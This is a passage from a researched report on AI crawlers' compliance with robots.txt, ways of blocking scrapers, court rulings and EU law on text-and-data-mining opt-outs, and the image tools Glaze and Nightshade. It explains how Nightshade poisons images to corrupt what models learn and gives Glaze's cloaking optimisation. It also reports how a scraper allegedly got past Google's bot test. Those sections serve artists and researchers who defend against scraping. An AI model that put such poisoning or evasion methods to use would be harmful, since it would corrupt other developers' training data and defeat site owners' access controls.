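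Compliance also varied widely between companies. Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot scored 1 under both of the stricter files, while ByteDance's Bytespider scored 0 and 0.03. GPTBot scored only 0.31 when one directory was open, but 1 when the site was closed. Applebot scored 0.04 on the closed site, although Apple promises to respect robots.txt. Applebot may still have been following its stated policy. According to Apple's documentation, it follows Googlebot's rules if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot, and the Duke file gave Googlebot access.

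In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt. On three other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week, so a photographer who adds a refusal today may wait more than a week for most of them to see it.

Impostors could account for some of the violations, since a bot can give another bot's name. For 18 bots, Kim and colleagues found a few requests from networks that the bots' operators rarely use. But only 33 of the 9,103 requests under Googlebot's name looked suspicious in this way, too few to explain much. The university's filters may have removed other impostors before the researchers could count them.

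Liu and colleagues ran a smaller test that shows more clearly how the big developers' crawlers behave. They set up two websites, one whose robots.txt disallowed all crawlers and one whose robots.txt disallowed AI crawlers by name. Over six months, nine AI crawlers visited. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot and Applebot (these sites had no Googlebot rules for Applebot to follow instead). Bytespider read robots.txt but ignored it, and ChatGPT-User fetched a page without reading it.

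### Fetchers that act for a user

ChatGPT-User is a fetcher, a bot that loads a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. According to HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, training crawlers still produce 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, but their share is shrinking (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI writes in its crawler documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates its visits. It took this position in December 2025, when it removed wording that had placed ChatGPT-User under robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI still tells advertisers that its crawlers stop immediately when a site disallows them, but it does not class ChatGPT-User as an automatic crawler. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, PPC Land reports, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers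 generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages for people using Claude.

OpenAI's position has some logic, since a person who opens a page in a browser doesn't consult robots.txt, and the assistant is fetching the page for a person. But someone who gets an answer from ChatGPT may never see the newspaper's page or its advertisements. A page fetched during a conversation can also still enter a training set, as Liu and colleagues point out, if the company later trains on its users' conversations.

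Smaller companies' fetchers had a worse record. Liu and colleagues asked thousands of apps in ChatGPT's store to visit their test sites. Behind the apps that could, they identified 23 fetchers run by outside companies. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one fetched the file and obeyed it. ChatGPT's and Meta's built-in assistants both obeyed the file, but that was in November 2024, before OpenAI changed its policy.

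The most widely quoted figures on disobedience come from TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI companies for access. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier share. By the fourth quarter it was 30%, according to Digiday. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page, whatever the bot's operator has promised, so its figures include both requests that break an operator's promise and fetcher visits that OpenAI says robots.txt may not cover.

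TollBit reports that about 15% of AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. This figure covers only one type of bot in one region, so it does not show a fall from 30%. Where European sites named ChatGPT-User, it still fetched pages closed to it on almost half of them, and the shares for Bytespider and Youbot were about as high.

ScalePost, a firm that tracks publishers' visibility in AI products, counted about a billion requests in 30 days from bots run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only 0.15% were for robots.txt, as Abu-Fadel reports. That low share is consistent with frequent checking, because a crawler can keep its copy of the file for a day and fetch thousands of pages in the meantime. The sample covered 50 or so publisher properties, so 0.15% of a billion is roughly 1,000 requests for the file per property per day. The companies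 were checking the rules often, though the figure doesn't measure whether they followed them.

### How refused pages still reach developers

Even if every crawler that gives its name obeyed every rule, a developer could still get a photographer's pictures from someone else. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for publishers, told Digiday that the firms backing the new opt-out token have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. Many scraping vendors do not follow robots.txt by default, according to TollBit (2026). Their customers' names never appear in the photographer's server log.

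Reposted copies of a site's pages, and copies already in Common Crawl's archive, stay available after the site blocks crawlers. The media company Ziff Davis alleges that OpenAI scraped its websites and also got its articles from existing collections of scraped pages.

### Blocking a crawler

A site that does not want to rely on crawlers obeying its instructions can refuse to send them the page. The California newsroom Bay City News did this, as Nakashima (2026) describes in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*. People Inc., a large US magazine publisher, now blocks bots by default. This raised the number of bots it blocks from about 2,000 to more than 30,000, according to Deck.

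**User-agent filters** are the simplest method. Every request includes a User-Agent line naming the sender. The server checks that name against a list and, if it matches, returns an error instead of the page. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites, first as an ordinary Chrome browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 14% of the sites turned the crawlers away, and only 2% of those sites also named the two crawlers in robots.txt.

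A filter stops crawlers that identify themselves, but not those disguised as Chrome. It also can't allow a crawler for one use and block it for another, so a site that wants to refuse training but stay in Google's search results still needs robots.txt. Filters with broad lists can also block archives. More than 340 local news outlets limit the Internet Archive's access to their journalism, according to a Nieman Lab headline from May 2026.

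**Published IP ranges** let a server check whether a crawler is the one it claims to be. OpenAI, for example, publishes the network addresses that GPTBot uses, so a server can reject a request that uses GPTBot's name but comes from a different address. Addresses are harder to fake than names, because the server sends its reply to the address. An undeclared crawler can avoid the check by not using a well-known crawler's name and by renting addresses from a proxy service, which passes its requests through other people's connections. Blocking those addresses may also block readers who share them, or researchers who use the same cloud provider.

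**Signed bot identity** replaces the address list with cryptographic signatures. The operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The server then uses the public key to check the signature. A crawler that copies GPTBot's name can't produce a valid signature without GPTBot's private key. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group has been developing a standard for this.

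A cryptographic signature proves who sent a request, and the site then decides whether to answer. An undeclared crawler doesn't sign its requests, so to catch it, a site would have to reject or test all unsigned traffic, which includes nearly every human reader. Small archives and academic projects would also have to set up keys and persuade sites to recognise them.

**Default blocking by content networks** means site owners don't have to set up the blocking themselves. Cloudflare's network sits between visitors and more than 20% of web domains, so it can block a crawler before the request reaches the site. In July 2026 it announced new defaults for domains that join from 15 September. On pages with advertisements, the defaults block training crawlers and bots that act for a user, but allow search crawlers. Defaults matter because few owners change settings. In October 2024, when Cloudflare's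 AI blocking was optional, Liu and colleagues found it switched on at only 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites they could classify.

If a crawler has several purposes, Cloudflare's new policy applies the strictest rule that covers any of them. Cloudflare says it will block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot for customers who choose to block training. A site owner who has not read the details could therefore unintentionally remove their site from search results.

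Cloudflare also gives some bots "Verified" status and withdraws it from those that abuse its signals. This threatens known companies but not undeclared crawlers, which have no status to lose. Networks look for undeclared crawlers by their behaviour, or make visitors pass a test. Google's SearchGuard, for example, sends unfamiliar visitors a small program that requests details about their browser. A person's browser responds without the person noticing, while simple scrapers fail. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) describes Google's allegation that the scraping company SerpApi got past the test by making its queries look human and by sharing one solution among many browsers.

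Tests of this kind also block people with good reasons to crawl. When Liu and colleagues measured blocking, 15% of the 10,000 sites blocked their research software even when it presented itself as Chrome, so they had to exclude those sites. Visible puzzles also delay readers, and Kim and colleagues note that AI has made them easier for bots to solve.

**Logins and paywalls** can stop any crawler without a valid account, whether or not it identifies itself as a crawler, if the server withholds the text. Some paywalls instead send the whole article and only cover it on the screen, so a crawler can still read it. A scraper can also open an account and copy pages as a subscriber, though the site can limit how many pages each account loads and trace the copying to the account.

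Requiring an account shuts out everyone who lacks one, including casual readers and public archives. A business that depends on advertising may be unable to give up those readers. Ziff Davis earns money largely from advertisements and commissions and keeps most of its articles free. It therefore relied on robots.txt, and then tried to persuade a court that the file had legal force.

### Requests and barriers in US law

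Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, it requires visitors to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Decrypting a film is the standard example of circumvention. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, argued that its robots.txt files were such measures and that OpenAI had circumvented them by ignoring them.

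Stein (2025), the federal judge in New York hearing *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler only has to ignore the request to reach the page. Stein also ruled that ignoring an instruction is not circumvention, which requires disabling the measure, for example by decrypting something or breaking into a computer.

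Ziff Davis then tried to add more serious allegations. It said that OpenAI had publicly promoted robots.txt as a way to keep GPTBot out, that employees had found compliance a hindrance, and that the company had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file. Liu and colleagues saw GPTBot obey robots.txt, but only on two small test sites, which cannot show how it behaved on Ziff Davis's sites. On 18 December Stein refused the amendment, reasoning that the section 1201 claim would fail even if every allegation were true, because robots.txt affects a bot only when the bot's maker chooses to heed it.

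Ziff Davis had relied on a 2007 case in which a court treated a robots.txt file as an access control. Stein found that case different because the file had prevented people from viewing archived pages through the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

The law professor Eric Goldman stresses in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the December 2025 opinion leaves open the most important legal questions about robots.txt, because it deals only with section 1201. OpenAI did not ask Stein to dismiss Ziff Davis's main claim, that training on its articles infringed copyright. A refusal in robots.txt might still matter in a copyright dispute like this or a contract dispute.

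Two 2026 rulings on an actual barrier, Google's SearchGuard, reached different conclusions. In California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's section 1201 claims against SerpApi on 20 July. The dismissal was permanent for the many search results that contain nothing under copyright. Google had also not shown that SearchGuard protected the copyrighted pictures in some results with their owners' authority, but she gave it 21 days to try again. She accepted that Google had adequately alleged circumvention.

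Reddit had more success in New York with a suit against SerpApi and Perplexity (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026). Reddit alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results, a third-party route that Reddit's own robots.txt cannot close. The defendants argued that Google's SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that any human can read. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to open for residents but not for other visitors. It let most of the DMCA claims proceed, including one against Perplexity for using the tool.

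The New York court said the results differed because the companies had alleged different facts. Google had said only that it held licences, whereas Reddit described terms that required protection against unauthorised access. Both courts decided only whether a complaint could go forward, not what the defendants did. If the New York reasoning holds, a photographer who puts a working challenge in front of his portfolio gains a possible claim against a scraper that defeats it, though he would still have to find out who the scraper was. Robots.txt alone does not give him that claim.

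## The EU copyright opt-out for text and data mining

EU copyright law lets anyone copy publicly accessible works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has refused, and the refusal normally has to be machine-readable if the work is online. In the EU, a robots.txt file can therefore determine whether a developer may legally copy an article, whereas Ziff Davis could not persuade a New York court that the file controls access to its articles. Courts in three countries have ruled on what "machine-readable" means, and their early rulings conflicted.

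### What Articles 3 and 4 allow

Copying a work normally requires the rights holder's permission, even if the copy never leaves a developer's server. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) obliges member states to make two exceptions to this rule for text and data mining (TDM). It defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The definition predates ChatGPT and does not mention model training.

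Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, museums and archives, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, for example through a subscription. Rights holders cannot opt out. White and Bogataj Jančič explain in *Articles 3-4* that a university may keep its copies and that neither a contract nor a technical protection measure can prevent this.

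The directive's preamble justifies the exception partly on the grounds that research mining does limited harm. For the same reason, member states need not pay rights holders compensation, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* notes. Refusals could also make research misleading, for example if every newspaper that disliked a study of how newspapers cover immigration dropped out of it. To stop companies from using a university as a front, the definition of a research organisation excludes any body that gives preferential access to its results to a company with decisive influence over it.

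Article 4 extends the mining exception to everyone and to any purpose, including profit, on three conditions. The miner must have lawful access to the work, which covers a page open to every visitor but not a pirated e-book. The miner may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content publicly available online.

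If the photographer makes a valid reservation, a commercial developer needs a licence from him to copy the portrait. If it copies the portrait without one, he can sue for ordinary copyright infringement. His reservation doesn't bind a university, because the European Union's *Article 4* leaves Article 3 unaffected. The violinist can't make a reservation because she owns no rights in the picture.

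Article 4(3) refers to the use of works, not to particular copies or web addresses. The photographer could therefore argue that a refusal on his own site also covers the newspaper's copy of the portrait. The developer would answer that its crawler visited only the newspaper's site and found no refusal there. The machine-readability cases have not settled who is right.

The preamble makes it less clear what form the refusal must take. Recital 18 accepts only machine-readable means for online content, but its examples include a website's terms and conditions, which lawyers write for human readers.

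### Which refusals a machine can read

In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome*, decided in Amsterdam in 2024, Dutch news publishers sued a media-monitoring company that copied from their sites. According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the district court held that Article 4(3) prescribes no single technical standard, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process a reservation. The publishers' robots.txt files named a few AI crawlers, such as GPTBot, but not HowardsHome's, so the court did not accept them as a reservation against the company. Under this reasoning, a list of crawler names neither tells unlisted crawlers to stay away nor reserves rights against them.

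The German case concerns the dataset LAION-5B. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, had licensed a picture to an agency. LAION's software downloaded it from the agency's website in the second half of 2021 to check whether it matched its description. Since at least January 2021, the agency's terms of use had forbidden visitors to use bots on the site for any purpose, including "downloading Content, indexing, scraping or caching any content on the website", according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

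The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024 because it regarded LAION as a research organisation under Article 3. The court treated a dataset that its makers give away free as non-commercial, whatever other people later do with it (translated in Pesch, 2025, *The case of LAION*). It did not need to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid reservation, but it remarked that plain language would probably be enough, since software could by then interpret it.

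The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 but disagreed with that remark. It held that Article 4 also covered LAION's download, because comparing a picture with its description is a form of TDM and the agency's terms had not excluded the picture from the exception. A refusal is machine-readable only if software can interpret the text, not merely detect it, well enough for an automated process to leave the work alone.

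A crawler can detect the agency's terms just by saving them as text, but to act on them it would have to find the right page among thousands, determine that the page governs a picture at another address, and determine that the clause forbids what it is about to do. The clause doesn't contain the words "text and data mining", as the court also noted. Read literally, it also forbids indexing, which the agency can't have wanted, because a search engine that obeyed it would stop sending the agency customers. A few lines of code can find the robots.txt rule `Disallow: /` and skip the pages without any such interpretation.

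The appeal judges considered only LAION's check of pictures against captions, and expressly did not decide whether later training of a generative model also counts as text and data mining. They allowed a further appeal because no higher court had yet ruled on copyright and AI training, heise's *AI Training* reports. The case is now pending at the Federal Court of Justice, according to the summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*

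In Denmark, the rental-housing site BoligPortal banned scraping and data mining in its data policy, an ordinary web page. In October 2025 the Maritime and Commercial Court accepted the ban as a valid reservation of rights and granted a preliminary injunction against ReData, a property-data company. The ruling came close to treating anything a person can read online as machine-readable.

The Danish Eastern High Court lifted the injunction on 12 May 2026. According to the summary *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S*, the court required that the automated processes typically used in scraping be able to recognise the refusal and then refrain from using the content. A further appeal is pending in this case too.

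| Ruling | How the rights holder refused | Did the refusal count? |
|---|---|---|
| *DPG Media v. HowardsHome*, Amsterdam, 2024 | robots.txt rules for named AI crawlers | Not against HowardsHome |
| *Kneschke v. LAION*, Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | Terms of use in plain English | Probably, in a remark that did not affect the result |
| *BoligPortal v. ReData*, Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | Data policy on a web page | Yes |
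| *Kneschke v. LAION*, Hanseatic Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | Terms of use in plain English | Not shown for 2021 |
| *BoligPortal v. ReData*, Danish Eastern High Court, May 2026 | Data policy on a web page | No |

### Why the date of the copying matters

The Hanseatic court considered what software could do in the second half of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. Whether an exception covers a copy is settled when the copy is made. If judges instead considered the technology available at trial, a copy that was legal in 2021 could become illegal because someone else released a better language model in 2023, and no developer could know whether its archive was lawful.

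Whether the same sentence binds a crawler can therefore depend on when the copying took place. Suppose the photographer has had "No AI training on my pictures" on his terms page since 2020. A start-up that copied the portrait in 2021 could rely on the Hanseatic ruling, because language models that could extract meaning from such a page were not yet widely available, but one that copies it in 2027 has a much weaker defence. Open Future doubts that the Hanseatic court would reach the same result on the same facts in 2025.

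Kneschke also lost partly because he lacked evidence. The court expected him to show that the agency's terms were machine-readable in 2021, so a rights holder in his position has to prove what software could do several years earlier. A robots.txt rule avoids most of this problem, because crawlers could parse the format long before 2021. But in 2021 robots.txt had no token for AI training, so a site owner could hardly have refused training without also refusing search engines.

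There is also disagreement over whether a court should consider the best software available at the time or the software scrapers ordinarily used. The Danish High Court's wording favours ordinary use, which gives small companies and researchers a standard they can meet with cheap tools. But it also lets the scraping industry set its own standard. If scrapers keep using software that can't read a terms page, a terms page never becomes a valid refusal, even when the developer buying the data has a language model that could read it.

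A reservation can't undo earlier copying, so a developer with an old enough archive can say that no reservation existed when its crawler visited. The photographer might reply that the developer copies the portrait again each time it loads the archive for a new training run, and that his reservation should cover those later copies. The LAION and BoligPortal rulings do not settle this question, which could matter more than any other for material already collected.

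### The opinion in *Like Company v. Google*

The Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such questions for every member state, and its first case on generative AI came from Hungary. Like Company runs several web portals, including one about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the Lake Balaton site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a summary, it described a 25-metre pool and complaints from critics, neither of which appeared in the article.

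Like Company sued Google under a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. It alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in answers. The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about answers.

Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advises the judges on the case, recommended in his opinion of 3 November 2026 that the Court reject the training questions as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had used Like Company's articles for training. In any case, he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

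Gemini can retrieve current web pages while it answers, so a correct summary of the dolphin article would not have shown that the article was in the training data. If other rights holders can't show that a developer trained on their work either, a court may never decide whether the developer respected their reservation.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) nonetheless gives his view on training, though he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. He concludes that training involves copying protected works, but that the TDM exception generally permits it. He also finds that this reading passes the three-step test, an international rule that limits copyright exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rights holder.

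Szpunar attaches two limits, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers. They must also respect machine-readable reservations. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a usual method and names Google-Extended as another. A reservation in terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably interpret it. This position is closer to the Hanseatic and Danish appeal rulings than to the first Danish ruling, but it leaves open who must prove what crawlers can interpret.

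Szpunar suggests that rights holders check whether a developer obeyed an opt-out by using the training data summary that the EU's AI Act requires from developers of large models. The summary is of limited use for this because it describes sources in outline and doesn't list every work.

The opinion is stricter about the chatbot's answers. Publishers don't own the facts in their articles, so Gemini may repeat those. But Google may infringe the press publishers' right if Gemini gets past a paywall or a block on scraping, or if an answer follows an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary meets that last test. He also rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to all have implicitly agreed to their use in Gemini's answers.

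An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court. The judges have begun their deliberations, and no judgment had followed by early December 2026. The opinion is the latest event in the timeline of Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The judges may leave the training questions unanswered, as Szpunar advises, and his remarks on Article 4 would then remain only persuasive. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, had also urged the Court to be cautious about using this case to settle the law on training.

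### Memorised lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*

A Munich court had already found a limit to the exception, based on what a model retains. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI's chatbot had returned the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that lyrics fixed in a model's parameters are a reproduction under copyright law, even if nobody can locate a particular line within them.

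The court then distinguished two kinds of copy. The TDM exception can cover copies of lyrics made to assemble a training set, because they prepare material for analysis. It does not cover lyrics fixed in the model's parameters by training, because that copy goes beyond preparing for analysis and can keep reproducing them. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the outputs. The court disagreed because the prompts had been simple, though it accepted that a user who deliberately gets the model to produce a copy might be responsible instead.

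Under both the Munich ruling and Szpunar's general rule, the developer of a model that memorises nothing may train on any work whose rightsholder has not opted out. But under the Munich court's reasoning, a developer needs a licence for memorised lyrics even if the songwriter never opted out, which makes the rule opt-in for those works.

A developer can't reliably sort works into these two groups before training, because memorisation depends partly on repetition and the developer may not know how many copies of a song its data contains. The ruling also helps famous authors most. Hit lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, while the portrait of the violinist appears on four, perhaps too few for a model to memorise it in a way that a court would recognise.

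The case has gone to the Munich Higher Regional Court. A week before the lower court's ruling, the High Court in London took a different view of models in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It decided that Stable Diffusion's parameters were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because they did not store them. Getty had not shown the court word-for-word output of the kind GEMA had, which explains some of the difference.

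### What the AI Act adds

Under copyright law, a rights holder must discover an infringement and sue. The EU's AI Act adds a duty that a regulator can enforce. Article 53(1)(c) requires a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, using state-of-the-art technology where needed.

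The AI Act's phrase "state-of-the-art" favours rights holders in the dispute over plain-language opt-outs. A court might excuse a scraper for using ordinary tools, but under the AI Act, a company with an advanced language model should use better ones. How much better is unclear, and no court has yet ruled on the phrase.

The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The preamble says the duty applies wherever a company trained its model, so that nobody gains an advantage by training in a country with weaker rules. Lawyers dispute whether a preamble can extend the duty that far, because copyright is territorial. The photographer can tell the AI Office that a company ignored his refusal, but the AI Act gives him no damages,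 so for compensation he still needs a copyright claim and evidence.

A company can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. In its copyright chapter, signatories commit to:

- write and follow a copyright policy;
- stay out of recognised piracy sites and not circumvent paywalls or similar barriers when crawling;
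- read and follow robots.txt, in the version standardised as RFC 9309, along with other suitable machine-readable protocols;
- take measures against outputs that infringe copyright;
- name a contact to whom rights holders can complain.

The commitments on crawling cover crawlers run by a signatory or on its behalf. They don't mention datasets that a signatory buys or downloads ready-made. The AI Act's general duty still applies to such data, but a company that finds a picture in an old archive may have no record of the robots.txt file that applied when the picture was crawled.

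The code names robots.txt and leaves the "other" protocols to be defined. A protocol qualifies if a recognised standards body has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used by rights holders and generally agreed in a process that the EU organises. In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation to draw up a list of such protocols. The many candidates included TDMRep, C2PA, the IPTC field, RSL and Cloudflare's Content Signals, each with its own vocabulary. Those differences matter under the Hanseatic court's test, because a crawler can act on a refusal only if it can determine what the refusal's terms cover.

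The consultation had not produced a settled standard by the autumn. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission dated 19 October, lists "No agreed standard" among the problems with rights reservations and says developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes that the EU develop a standard and run a registry of opt-outs. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar described uniform standards in his November opinion as desirable and on the way.

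If the list included the IPTC field, a signatory could no longer easily justify discarding the refusal in the photographer's image file. Without a list, he can reasonably rely only on robots.txt, which he may not control. RFC 9309 covers the syntax of the October policy token but not its meaning, so for now a signatory that hasn't promised to support the token could argue that the code does not yet require it to.

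### Opt-out or licensing

The main argument for an opt-out rule is that asking every owner for permission first would be expensive. Most of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries give no reliable clue to who owns the picture. If finding and contacting each owner cost only ten cents, clearing the dataset would cost $585 million before any licence fees. Large developers might pay that, but university spin-offs and small companies could not. Szpunar's opinion also cites the considerable transaction costs of individual licences.

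Google (2026), in its submission to the Commission's review of the copyright directive, argues that Article 4 encourages innovation and gives companies a reason to make commercial deals. The second claim is plausible for a large publisher, which can reserve its rights and then sell permission. Google adds that changing the rules before the AI Office's powers took effect would be premature. Those powers took effect in August 2026, which weakens the argument somewhat, although the AI Office has had little time to use them.

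A more principled defence is that copyright protects expression, not facts, styles or statistical patterns. On this view, if a model learns from a million portraits how light falls on a face and retains none of the portraits, a photographer has lost nothing that copyright was meant to protect. The Munich ruling shows that this defence fails when a model memorises lyrics, because lyrics are expression.

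Opponents object that the rule puts the burden on the wrong party, since the developer chooses to copy but the photographer has to learn of the practice and keep a valid opt-out signal in place. Some lawyers also think the rule violates the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which forbids countries to make the enjoyment of copyright depend on formalities. Defenders reply that an author keeps full copyright without doing anything, and that Article 4(3) only defines the limits of one exception. This reply is stronger as law than as a description of the photographer's position, because he has no protection against this use until he opts out.

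A right to refuse is also less useful if exercising it harms the publisher. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises Szpunar for writing that publishers are in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles. Elsewhere in the opinion, Szpunar accepts that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, and that blocking them may affect a site's place in search results. A publisher that refuses may therefore lose readers, while the chatbot can use another publisher's articles. Schrepel's objection is strongest for grounding, because Google-Extended already lets publishers refuse Gemini training without leaving ordinary search. The Code of Practice also encourages signatories with search engines to prevent such refusals from harming a site's indexing.

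In a resolution adopted in March 2026, the European Parliament called for much more than the present rules require. It wants EU copyright law to apply to every generative model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. It also wants itemised disclosure of the protected works used and fair pay for rights holders, and it favours giving the EU's Intellectual Property Office a role in managing opt-outs. The resolution does not change the law, since only the Commission can propose legislation, but it put pressure on the review of the directive that was already under way.

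The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU model. British law has an exception only for non-commercial research, so a developer that copies works in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs permission. In December 2024, the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, much like Article 4. Of those who answered its online questionnaire, 88% wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's plan. Creators had campaigned for responses, so these figures do not measure public opinion. Few technology companies supported the plan either, and many wanted a broader exception. In a March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence before changing the law.

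A country can require a licence for every copy made on its territory, but a developer can avoid the requirement by making the copies elsewhere. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. Parliament's proposal to attach the duty to the sale of the model is an attempt to stop developers from avoiding it by training abroad.

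Licensing fees also go to whoever holds the rights, who may not be the person who objects. If the newspaper bought all rights in the photographer's later work, it can license those pictures to a developer and keep the fee. The photographer cannot opt those pictures out either, because only the newspaper can reserve the rights.

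## How artists cloak and poison their images

A refusal in robots.txt applies only to the site that hosts it, and many websites remove refusals stored in the metadata of uploaded pictures. An artist can avoid both problems by changing a picture's pixels before publishing it, so that a model trained on the picture learns something false. The change remains in the picture when someone copies it to another site.

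The two best-known tools for cloaking and poisoning images are Glaze and Nightshade, free programs from a research group at the University of Chicago. Glaze cloaks images so that a model misreads one artist's style. Nightshade poisons them to corrupt what a model learns about a concept, such as "dog", which affects everyone who later uses that model. People have downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times, according to the website of LightShed, a research tool that removes their effects.

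### How Glaze computes a cloak

Glaze is a defence against style mimicry, in which someone trains a finished image generator a little further (fine-tuning) on one artist's pictures so that it makes new pictures in that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that this can take only 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

Before a generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from a picture, a network called a feature extractor converts it into a list of numbers, or features. These describe the picture's subject, colours, layout and style in compressed form, and the generator learns to connect them with the caption. Carefully chosen small changes to the pixels can make the features quite different while the picture looks the same to a person.

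Glaze makes those changes in three steps:

1. It chooses a target style. In the experiments there were 1,119 candidates, mostly historical painters and genres. The software ranks them by how far their features lie from the artist's own and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A closer style might make no visible difference to the imitations, and a more distant one would require a more visible cloak.
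2. It makes a private copy of the picture in the target style, for example the violinist's portrait as an oil painting by Van Gogh.
3. It searches for a faint change to the original that brings its features close to those of the private copy.

Shan and colleagues write the third step as an optimisation problem:

minimise over δ: Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

- x is the original picture, and δ is the cloak, the change to its pixels.
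- T is the target style, and Ω(x, T) is the copy of x in that style.
- Φ is the feature extractor, and Dist is the distance between two sets of features.
- |δ| is how different the cloaked picture looks to a person, and p is the most difference the artist will accept.

If images had only two features, one for subject and one for style, the portrait might have the features (0.8, 0.2) and its Van Gogh copy (0.8, 0.9). They differ only in style, so the search would shift the style feature as far as it could while keeping visible changes to the image small. A cloak that moved the portrait to (0.8, 0.7) would cut the squared distance to the copy from 0.49 to 0.04. Real features don't separate subject from style this neatly, so Glaze needs the restyled copy as a guide.

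In practice, the software minimises a sum that includes a penalty for visible change:

‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to people. The penalty is zero while the cloak stays within the limit p, and above that limit it grows at a rate set by α. Cloaking one picture took 1.2 minutes on a fast graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

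Glaze does little to protect the people shown in a picture, because it leaves the picture's subject unchanged. Shan and colleagues found that captioning software still described cloaked pictures correctly. This helps blind people who rely on such software, but it also means that a model can still learn a person's face. Anti-DreamBooth aims to prevent people from making fake pictures of a particular person. It changes a photograph to make the generator's estimates of the noise added to it during training as wrong as possible.

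### The first tests of Glaze

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on art by four working artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces, and by 195 historical artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a weaker generator on each artist's work, with and without cloaks. They then showed people from the art community four imitations beside four originals and asked how well the protection had worked. The surveys had 1,156 participants, recruited through artists' professional networks.

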